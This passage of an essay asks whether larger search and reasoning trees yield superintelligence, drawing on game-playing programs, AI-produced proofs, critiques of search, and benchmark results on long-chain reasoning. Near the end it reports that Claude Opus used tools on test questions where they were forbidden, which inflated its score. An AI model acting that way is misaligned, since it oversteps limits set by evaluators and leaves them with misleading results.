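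In these systems, more training largely means more search done in advance, with the results stored in the network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero programs that played two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Most of the training computation went into generating games, with a tree search at every move, and correcting the network took much less.

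Jones also found that a Hex program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. The odds would be the same in a simpler contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Jones treats this similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. If it's more than that, added computation may have just given the Hex programs more strategies to pick from rather than a new kind of insight.

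### Grandmaster chess without looking ahead

If training can store the results of search, a good enough network might not have to search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The network plays the legal move it rates highest.

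A chess program that builds no explicit tree during the game reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training set. The program can therefore play better than almost all humans without an explicit tree, which is evidence against the view that strong play requires a large one.

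One reply is that Stockfish had already built the trees. It searched each move for 50 milliseconds, which adds up to about 24 years of computing time for the whole training set. The network learned an imperfect approximation of the results. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711. Ruoss and colleagues say this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the program that supplied the labels.

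The network also needed help to finish games, because a player that can't look ahead can recognize a winning position without knowing how to win it. When several moves all looked like certain wins, the network tended to switch between plans and sometimes threw the win away. If it put all of its top five moves above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

In the same tournament, AlphaZero scored 1992 using only its network's position estimates and 2470 with 400 search passes per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, scored 2418 without search and 2858 with it. Search therefore added about 480 points to AlphaZero's score and 440 to Leela's. But Leela without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with it, so Leela's better network added almost as many points as AlphaZero's search did. Ruoss and colleagues warn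 against reading too much into such comparisons, since the programs differ in training and in the information they receive about earlier moves.

A huge search can also miss what a good network detects. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a "fortress", a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still estimated its advantage at 7, on a scale where 3 means a better than 99% chance of winning. Its estimate stayed above 3 for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Leela was searching too, so the game doesn't show intuition beating search. Stockfish misjudged the positions at the ends of its branches, and adding more branches of the same kind didn't correct this.

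### AlphaProof and proofs as moves

Finding a proof is like playing a single-player game, except that the number of possible next lines is unlimited. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof makes the similarity exact by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the system as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm.

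The root of AlphaProof's tree is the statement to prove, and each move is a Lean command, such as one that applies a known theorem or splits the problem into cases. Lean either rejects the command or returns what is left to prove. A path succeeds when nothing is left to prove.

In the example of a² + b² = 6c², one command might split the problem by the remainders of a and b when divided by 3, and Lean would return each combination as a separate goal. The proof has to deal with all of these goals, whereas the branches of the earlier tree were alternatives. A single move can therefore multiply the work as well as advance the proof.

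AlphaProof's network learned by trial and error on a large collection of problems translated into Lean. According to DeepMind, it received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a small penalty for every step, which encouraged short proofs. Some of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because a badly translated theorem is often false and disproving it also trains the network.

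At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, DeepMind's system scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 won gold, so the system was very good but not yet superhuman. The score reflects the network and the search combined, so it doesn't show how well the network would have done alone.

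### Problems that no one had solved

Progress since then has been fast. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections alone can't account for a rise this large.

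Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, by contrast, consists of open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 within the fixed budget. The difference matters for the argument about trees because someone has already followed a path to any known answer. An open problem may have no path within reach, or only one that is much longer or starts somewhere unexpected.

Neither score separates the model's ability from the amount of search it did. Tier 4 compares different models released more than a year apart, and the newer ones may also spend more computation on each question. Rerunning the Erdős set with ten times the computation would be more informative. If the score rose from 2 to 20, the limit was mostly search, and if it stayed at 2, the model probably lacked the ideas.

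OpenAI has in effect tried a much larger budget, on a different problem and with a stronger model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which is called a "blowup". This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced a proof that a blowup can happen in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on September 8, 2026.

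An unreleased model produced the proof, running as roughly 10,000 agents, copies that work in parallel and message each other. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the run cost millions of dollars. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote around 130 billion tokens (word fragments).

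Someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need more than 3,000 years to read all this, assuming three words for every four tokens. The resulting paper has 166 pages. If a page of mathematics takes about 1,500 tokens, the agents wrote half a million tokens for each token in the paper. Much of the rest may have been checking or coordination, and OpenAI's totals don't show the depth or breadth of any reasoning tree. Still, no person could hold this much reasoning in mind, and even a whole field of mathematicians would struggle to read it.

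We can't tell how much the size of the search mattered, because the search was enormous and the model was also better. Axios quotes OpenAI as calling the new model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra," and the company said that a step change in performance was part of what prompted the attempt. To separate the effect of the model from that of the search, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100 copies of the new model and to 10,000 copies of Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports a smaller run, in which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and produced a result on the related Euler equations. But that problem was easier, so we can't infer from it how few agents would have been enough for Navier–Stokes.

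Laboratories rarely publish such comparisons. They have little reason to, because customers and investors mostly want to know whether the system solved the problem.

Earlier human work had also brought the problem close to a solution. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The agents started from decades of published work on fluids, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned Go without comparable human work.

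### How far the new proofs have been checked

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in both Lean and prose. The proof relies on an outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes the Clay Institute as saying that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried."

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof.

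A stronger version of the result is still open to doubt. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times reports that they hadn't yet released the numerical data for a key step, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 results are confirmed. The breadth is impressive, because no research group writes 722 papers in a few weeks, but the total doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much search each success required.

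Three weeks later, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on November 10, after confirming that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem. The committee hasn't released the 1,147-page written proof and doesn't claim to understand it fully.

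The proof extends techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." If he's right, the machine did a great deal of skilled work using a known approach. That would be speed or collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, a fairly natural result of a large search, but it wouldn't be evidence of ideas beyond human reach.

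The most striking case so far is the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

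Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then supplied key steps he admits he hasn't mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration produced over 250,000 pages. The page count doesn't show how much of that reasoning led to dead ends rather than the final argument, or how much of the result came from the value of Claude's ideas rather than the number of attempts it could make.

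These proofs make it very hard to argue that AI only repeats what people already know. Several meet the stricter of the two human standards, because the whole mathematical community had tried and failed to get those results. The proofs are much weaker evidence about why the AI succeeded. In Go and Hex, researchers varied the amount of search and measured the effect, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for the proofs of 2026.

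### Fixed rules and an exact check

Go and formal mathematics have fixed rules, so a program can try any move and compute exactly what follows, without waiting for real-world feedback. It can also check, exactly and with little computation, who won a game or whether a proof is valid. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days and determine the winner of each, and a computer can check a Lean proof that no human referee could finish reading.

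Before the recent proofs, Varoquaux (2025) wrote in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* that AI might become superintelligent in mathematics, as it had in Go, because in both it's easy to verify whether one has "won". For the same reason, he thought general superintelligence was still far off. His prediction about mathematics now looks very good.

Even with the check, the program still needs judgment during the search. In Go and chess, the check comes only at the end of the game, and until then the program relies on estimates. That is how Stockfish's evaluation of a fortress could be wrong for 100 moves. Lean checks every step, but only for validity, and a valid step may not help complete the proof. In both cases, though, the check eventually shows whether the program succeeded, and the program can train on that result.

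## The case that a larger search is not superintelligence

Go and formal mathematics suit search unusually well, and even there the programs needed good guesses as well as large trees. Several critics go further and argue that no amount of extra search would constitute superintelligence because search leaves out something essential, though they disagree about what that is.

### Fast calculation and realistic assumptions

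A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any mathematician, but nobody thinks it's more intelligent. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) use this comparison in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* to argue that computing power isn't intelligence. They then use decision theory to say what intelligence is. Decision theory describes a choice by listing the available actions, the possible states of the world, and how good each action would be in each state.

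The decision maker first discards any action that is sometimes worse than another and never better. It then needs a rule for choosing among the rest, such as *minimax regret*. An action's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best action for that state, and the rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

A machine can do all of this better than a person. Dominitz and Manski place intelligence in an earlier step, deciding which states are possible. Someone who lists too few is overconfident, and someone who lists too many is ignoring credible information.

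Suppose a doctor has to choose between an established drug that helps 60% of patients and a new one that helped 70% in a small trial. If the 70% is accurate, the new drug is the better choice. But the trial may have left out the sickest patients, and the true figure may be 30%. If the doctor considers both possibilities, the new drug's largest regret is 30 percentage points and the old drug's is 10, so minimax regret favors the old one. A computer given only the first possibility would choose the new drug, even if it were a billion times faster.

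The usual reply is that enough speed would still beat people. A calculator does one narrow thing quickly, but a machine that did everything a good researcher does, a thousand times faster, would be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours, and it could spend some of that time reconsidering its assumptions. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², the solver reframed the problem by switching from comparing sizes to comparing remainders, and that switch was an ordinary branch of the tree.

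This reply works if the machine already has good judgment for the extra speed to multiply. A fast reasoner with poor judgment about what's possible reaches bad conclusions sooner. In mathematics, a verifier eventually shows which framing worked, so a model can learn from its mistakes, but the doctor has no such check before treating anyone.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI will surpass people at choosing realistic assumptions. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning research usually handles missing data by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. But this is evidence about researchers' habits. A language model could question the assumption if asked, and it could read the published papers that describe the better methods Dominitz and Manski recommend. They also concede that AI may someday find a way of handling uncertainty that nobody can imagine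 now. Their distinction between computing and framing is therefore more convincing than their forecast.

### Concepts that the search doesn't start with

A search can only choose among the steps available to it. AlphaGo Zero found moves that professionals hadn't considered, but it never had to invent a new kind of move, because the rules of Go define what a move is. Mathematics and science often advance when someone introduces a new concept. A solver without the concept of remainders could compare the sizes of a² + b² and 6c² forever without making progress.

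Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, make a similar point about ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored cells before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One approach is to write a small programming language of useful operations and have a computer try combinations until one reproduces the examples. The winner of the 2020 contest solved 19% of the puzzles this way, and refined versions later reached 36%. But the computer only combined operations that a person had chosen.

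Knoop and Chollet describe intelligence as the ability to produce new abstractions for a situation one hasn't prepared for. They put memorized facts at the bottom of a scale and general procedures, such as an algorithm that adds any two numbers, further up. The ability to create such procedures unaided is near the top. They thought language models hadn't reached the level of general procedures. For example, the models could decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed distance along the alphabet, but only for distances common in online examples.

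Later results have undermined that assessment of language models. When Knoop and Chollet wrote, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 21% on ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, has since verified a score of 98% on the original version for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score may partly reflect practice, since laboratories have had years to train on puzzles of this type, but it shows that language models can solve them.

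A language model can also add to the operations it works with. Its steps are text, so it can write down a definition, prove a lemma or program a tool, and then use the result in later steps. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, compare this with the design of computer chips. A chip with a handful of simple instructions can carry out any computation, but designers add complex instructions because they save time. Similarly, mathematicians turn a sequence of steps they keep repeating into a named theorem, which shortens later proofs and makes the theorem itself easier to think of.

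In formal logic, a new definition never makes a new theorem provable, because the defined term can always be replaced with what it stands for. But it can greatly reduce the search by making the tree shallower. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with ten options at each, and a single lemma could replace ten of those steps. With the lemma as an eleventh option, the solver needs only 11 steps, and the number of paths falls from 10²⁰ to 11¹¹, or about 3 × 10¹¹. A computer that checks a billion paths a second would finish in under five minutes instead of three thousand years, not counting the work of proving the lemma.

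The solver has to choose the right lemma to add, though. If it adds a thousand and only one is useful, every step has 1,010 options and the number of paths rises to about 10³³, far more than with no lemmas. Achille and Soatto likewise describe deciding which operations to add as a key problem for reasoning models.

So search can reach new concepts, but finding the right one may be extremely unlikely. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem, proposing a definition counts as a step, so γ must stay above its floor there too. A model that does well at routine algebra might have a one-in-five chance of finding the right move at most steps, but a one-in-a-trillion chance at the step that needs a new idea. The theorem still applies if a collection of problems contains a few such steps, but not if most of the interesting problems contain one.

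The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle how often models can introduce a major concept by themselves. People supplied the basic approach for both Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann Hypothesis, so neither case shows a model doing this, but it would be rash to conclude that models can't.

### Questions that thinking can't answer

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that any set of data supports only so much inference. In one of its examples, you know that a woman has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second is female. However intelligent you are, you can't deduce the sex of the third. The post is partly a response to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. According to the post,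 three frames don't contain enough information to distinguish our universe from all the others that would look the same.

Dominitz and Manski give a more practical example. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4% of the respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If r is the response rate and p is Trump's support among respondents, his support among everyone lies somewhere between

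pr and pr + (1 − r).

For this poll, the range runs from 0.7%, if no non-respondent supported him, to 99.4%, if they all did.

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer. Interviewing ten times as many people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents of the same age, education and so on. A reasoning tree could compare thousands of ways of weighting the answers, but the answers alone wouldn't show which was right. Past elections offer some guidance if the gap between respondents and non-respondents stays roughly stable.

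This difficulty is more severe in medicine. A patient who takes one drug can't also show how they would have done on the other. A well-run randomized trial solves this for the average patient, but in real trials some participants drop out and others don't take the drug they were assigned.

One reply is that an agent can gather new data as well as think. It can telephone some of the non-respondents again, look up records or run an experiment. Dominitz and Manski accept that a different kind of data can solve these problems, even though more of the same kind can't. An agent's reasoning tree can include experiments as steps, with each result determining which branch to follow next.

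Good reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Imagine a million equally plausible hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and experiments that each give a reliable yes or no. Someone who tests the hypotheses one at a time needs about half a million experiments on average. Someone who can always design an experiment that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses needs about 20. But no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than 20, however long the experimenter thinks beforehand.

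The time experiments take also limits how fast an agent can learn. With enough money for laboratories, it can search broadly by running a thousand experiments at once, but a deep search is harder to speed up because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Five two-year drug trials run in sequence take ten years, even if a machine can plan each one in a second. Other experiments can't be run at all. Dominitz and Manski point out that the Earth has only one climate history, so several climate models can fit it reasonably well and still make different predictions about the future.

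These limits apply to people as much as to machines. Superintelligence requires being far better than people, not knowing everything. A system that needed 20 experiments where human scientists needed 2,000 would have a very strong claim to being superintelligent, at least in that field. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also says that superintelligence is possible, and argues only that it would have to build up a large stock of knowledge first. So the need for data undermines the idea of a machine that works everything out in isolation, but it's a much weaker objection to a machine that can investigate.

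### Search without insight

If a problem has a reliable verifier, there is a method that solves it without any knowledge of the subject. The mathematician Leonid Levin described it in the 1970s, and it works by trying every possible computer program:

1. Treat every string of 0s and 1s as a program. The strings form a tree with two branches at each node.
2. Run the shortest programs briefly and give any answers they produce to the verifier.
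3. In each later round, allow programs that are one bit longer, and double the running time of all the earlier ones.
4. Stop when the verifier accepts an answer.

The doubling matters because some programs never finish, so the method can't afford to wait for one before trying the next. Achille and Soatto state the resulting guarantee as

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x).

Here x is the problem, A is the best program for problems of that kind, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, and T_A and T_U are the running times of A and the universal search. The full version includes a further constant for overhead. The search is slower than the best specialized program by a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In principle, this one method could find a proof of any provable theorem.

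The drawback is the factor 2^ℓ(A). If the best program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and runs for 1,000 steps, the universal search may need about 10³³ steps. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40 million years. If earlier experience let the machine describe the same program in 40 bits, the search would take about a thousandth of a second.

For checkable problems, then, learning determines how long a solver takes to succeed, not whether it eventually will. Achille and Soatto quantify this for language models, which choose their steps at random according to learned probabilities. They divide the length of a solution's path by the probability that the model takes that path, and show that a suitable tree search can find the solution by visiting at most twice that many nodes. For a 20-step solution with a one-in-ten chance at each step, the ratio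 is 20/10⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10²¹. If training raises the chance to one in two, the ratio falls to about 21 million.

Unlike the Diligent Learner, this search learns nothing from its dead ends, so both figures are still exponential in the number of steps.

Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the speed-up from training equals the amount of information about the solution that the solver has gained from its training data. A solver with more time therefore needs less of this information. If a problem would take 2⁶⁰ steps without training, a solver limited to 2⁴⁰ steps needs 20 bits, while one allowed 2⁶⁰ steps needs none. As models are allowed more steps, their scores could keep improving while they rely less and less on what they have learned. Achille and Soatto call such a system a "savant", and they propose measuring intelligence by the rate of success per unit of time or computation.

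Knoop and Chollet also treat efficiency as central, but in a slightly different sense: they define intelligence by how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill. They compare a skill to a road network, which takes people only where its roads already go, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places.

One of their examples is an ARC-AGI entry by the programmer Ryan Greenblatt. He had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. The entry scored 43%, and the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. A large enough data center could do it, but he doesn't think that would be general intelligence, because a person solves a puzzle by noticing a couple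 of possible rules and checking them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently didn't get its 98% that way, because it cost 52 cents per puzzle, which would leave about half a cent for every million programs. This is a large gain in intelligence by Achille and Soatto's measure. It's harder to judge by Knoop and Chollet's, because the price doesn't include the experience that went into training.

Someone could object that none of this matters in practice, since few patients will care whether a machine found their cure through insight or by trying everything. Bostrom also defines superintelligence by how well an intellect performs across fields, so a savant with unlimited computing power might qualify wherever a verifier exists.

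But Achille and Soatto's result makes raw success unimpressive only when computing power is unlimited, which it never is. A millionfold increase in hardware saves a savant only 20 bits of learning. Brute force is hopeless on problems with long solutions, so a machine that solves many of them on a limited computing budget must have learned a great deal. That makes its success quite impressive and helps the other side's case.

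The result also covers only problems with a verifier. A universal search on an infinitely fast computer couldn't identify the sex of the third sibling, because it would generate "male" and "female" at once but couldn't check which was correct.

### What more reasoning steps add

Theorists have also studied what long reasoning lets a language model compute, and their mathematical results support the case for deeper trees. Current language models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so a model that answers immediately can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations.

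*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that nearly all known results place such models inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of components can solve. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), the class includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers. But most theorists believe it excludes some simple tasks with many consecutive steps, such as working out the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps.

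A chain of thought removes this limit, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back before the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, restate their theorem as

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors.

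TIME(t) is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps on an input of length n. CoT(t) is the class that transformers can solve with about t words of reasoning. The first half of the theorem holds because a transformer can imitate the machine, recording each step as one word and reconstructing the machine's memory from the earlier words. The second half holds because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer, but this takes more time because every new word depends on all the earlier ones.

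If the number of reasoning steps t is a polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists treat the problems in P as the ones that are practical to solve.

Le and colleagues prove that the benefit of more steps continues beyond any fixed length. For any reasonable number of steps r that is at least the input length n, and any ε above zero, transformers can solve some problems in r^(1+ε) steps that they can't solve in r. For instance, some problems need more than about n² steps but no more than n^2.01. The proof assumes the opposite, then pads the input with blank symbols to extend that assumption from short chains to longer ones. Repeating this step eventually contradicts a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time.

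This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that a chain of thought takes transformers beyond TC⁰. Theorists also know the minimum length of reasoning for a few specific problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that one simplified type of transformer needs a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input to do multiplication or parity. Parity is the problem behind Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's row of coins.

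All these theorems are about what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings. They don't imply that training would find those settings, and the coin puzzle shows how training can fail even when a simple solution exists.

Extra reasoning steps don't make exponential search practical. With a polynomial number of steps, a model can solve only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Many search problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, have no known polynomial-time solution, and most theorists believe that none exists. A transformer could try every route if it had exponentially many steps, as could any computer. Running many copies of a model at once, like using a faster computer, lets the search go only a few steps deeper.

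These are worst cases, and real problems are often easier. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* claims that finding the exact shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. That's true if you try every route, but specialized programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out huge numbers of routes without examining them. A model might learn similar shortcuts for other problems, although no theorem guarantees that they exist.

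### Which objections defeat the inference

Levin's search is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently large reasoning tree amounts to superintelligence. Its tree eventually contains every program anyone could write, yet a schoolchild would still outperform it on most problems if it ran on a real computer. This objection is much weaker against Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose learner is supposed to succeed with a small tree because it has learned which steps to try.

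The other objections describe conditions a trained searcher must meet to become superintelligent. It has to propose useful concepts often enough for the search to find them, and in empirical fields it also has to gather evidence and wait for results. The calculator objection is the hardest to assess because it applies mainly to decisions like the doctor's, where nobody can check the framing in advance. A machine could meet the first condition in mathematics and become far better than any mathematician, yet have no special ability to judge which drug trials to trust. It would fall well short of Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, which covers "practically every field".

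## Does the chance of a correct next step survive at depth?

The Diligent Learner's tree stays small only if γ, the chance of a correct next step, doesn't fall toward zero as the chain of reasoning grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that it doesn't. Other researchers have since tested language models on long artificial tasks and found that the models often get worse as the chain grows, but do much better when they can run code or when each step goes to a fresh copy of the model.

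### How fast γ can fall

If γ is the same at every step, halving it only about doubles the work in the earlier example, where the depth limit is 50 and δ = 0.05.

| γ | Attempts allowed per step | Abandoned lines, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 1,666 |
| 0.05 | 139 | 6,762 |
| 0.0125 | 553 | 27,048 |
| 0.00625 | 1,106 | 54,145 |

If γ keeps shrinking as the chain gets longer, the number of attempts needed per step can grow exponentially, which is the growth backtracking was supposed to remove. Suppose γ begins at 0.2 and halves at every step. The solver then needs about 18,000 attempts at step 10, 18 million at step 20 and 10¹⁶ at step 49.

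If γ declines more gently, for example as 0.2 divided by the step number, the solver needs only 1,693 attempts at step 49, and the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth. The theorem's fixed minimum for γ is therefore stricter than an efficient search requires. But an exponential decline would make deep searches infeasible, and detecting one requires measuring γ at several depths.

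### Rebuilding a circuit one term at a time

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a task that does this. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The model has to work out a hidden logical circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs.

The circuit consists of many terms. Each term depends on three of twelve input bits and gives 1 only if all three are 1. Each term also has its own switch, which is a further input bit. The circuit adds up the terms that are switched on, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In symbols,

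f(a, v) = a₁M₁(v) ⊕ a₂M₂(v) ⊕ … ⊕ aₙMₙ(v),

where v is the twelve bits, aⱼ is the switch for term j, Mⱼ(v) is the product of that term's three bits, and ⊕ is the special addition. The output is 1 if an odd number of active terms give 1, and 0 otherwise.

The model has to find the terms in order. At depth g, it receives the correct first g terms and a new batch of examples. In these examples, the next term is always on, all later terms are off, and the earlier ones are on or off at random. The model can compute and cancel the earlier terms' contribution to each example, which leaves only the new term's output.

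Suppose the first term depends on bits 1, 2 and 3, the second depends on bits 2, 5 and 7, and the model is looking for the third. In one example, both earlier terms are switched on, every bit is 1 except bits 5 and 9, and the circuit gives 0. The first term contributes 1, and the second contributes 0 because bit 5 is 0. The third must therefore contribute 1 to bring the total back to 0, so all of its bits are 1, which rules out bits 5 and 9. A short program can repeat this with more examples almost instantly, ruling out bits until only three remain.

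The earlier terms alone don't help, because Koplow and colleagues choose every term independently at random. There are 220 ways to choose three bits from twelve, so a guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

The examples alone don't help much either. A solver that doesn't know the earlier terms can't cancel them, and once two of them are on, the circuit's output matches the new term's output almost exactly half the time. Comparing many examples might still reveal something, since they all share the same hidden terms. But in simulations on 2,000 circuits at each depth, solvers with incomplete information tended to fall to chance, while a solver with both the earlier terms and the examples kept succeeding.

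Supplying the correct earlier terms lets the researchers score each step separately. If a model worked through the whole circuit alone, it would be hard to tell whether it failed at step 127 because that step was hard or because it had made a mistake at step 3. Each step also has exactly one right answer, so scoring it only requires comparing two sets of three numbers.

### Results with and without code

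At depth 15, without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the next term in 10 of 10 tries and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. At greater depths, both failed almost completely unless they could write and run code:

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
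| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would produce about one success in 200 tries. The two models together had six at depth 127, so they were still doing slightly better than chance, but at depth 255 they had one. The results with code at depth 255 count only completed runs, so they may look slightly better than they should.

A small error rate on each term could explain the whole collapse, though Koplow and colleagues didn't measure that rate. At depth 127, about 64 earlier terms are active in a typical example, and misjudging one of them flips the result. A model that misjudged each active term 1% of the time would cancel the earlier terms correctly in about 93% of the examples at depth 15, 64% at depth 127 and 54% at depth 255, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the model wrongly concludes that the new term gave 1, it rules out a bit that belongs in the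 answer.

Smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, collapsed at lower depths than the frontier models when they worked without code. With code, they behaved as if they were using nearly all of the earlier terms, however many there were, so their error rate no longer depended on depth. The average number of tokens at depth 31 changed by at most about 35%, so writing more doesn't alone explain the improvement. The 4-billion-parameter thinking model often had to run and fix its program several times.

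The researchers also tested whether the models needed to run the code, or only to plan and write it. They let the Qwen models keep their history but switched off further code execution. Accuracy dropped to between 0 and 0.4%, no better than guessing, so the models needed the computer to do the calculation. The researchers didn't repeat this test on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, but those models' poor scores without tools suggest that they would have struggled too.

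Even with code, a long chain needs some way to correct errors. If every step had the 98% success rate that Claude Opus 4.8 reached at depth 255, a solver that never backtracked would get all 255 steps right about 0.6% of the time.

### A collapse that search could survive

Koplow and colleagues first released this work under the title *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*. In January 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 60 questions each, spread over three depths, and forbade tools on half of them. Opus often used tools anyway, which inflated its no-tools score. They concluded that progress toward "superintelligence" depends less on deeper search or more test-time compute than on systems that can build and use tools.

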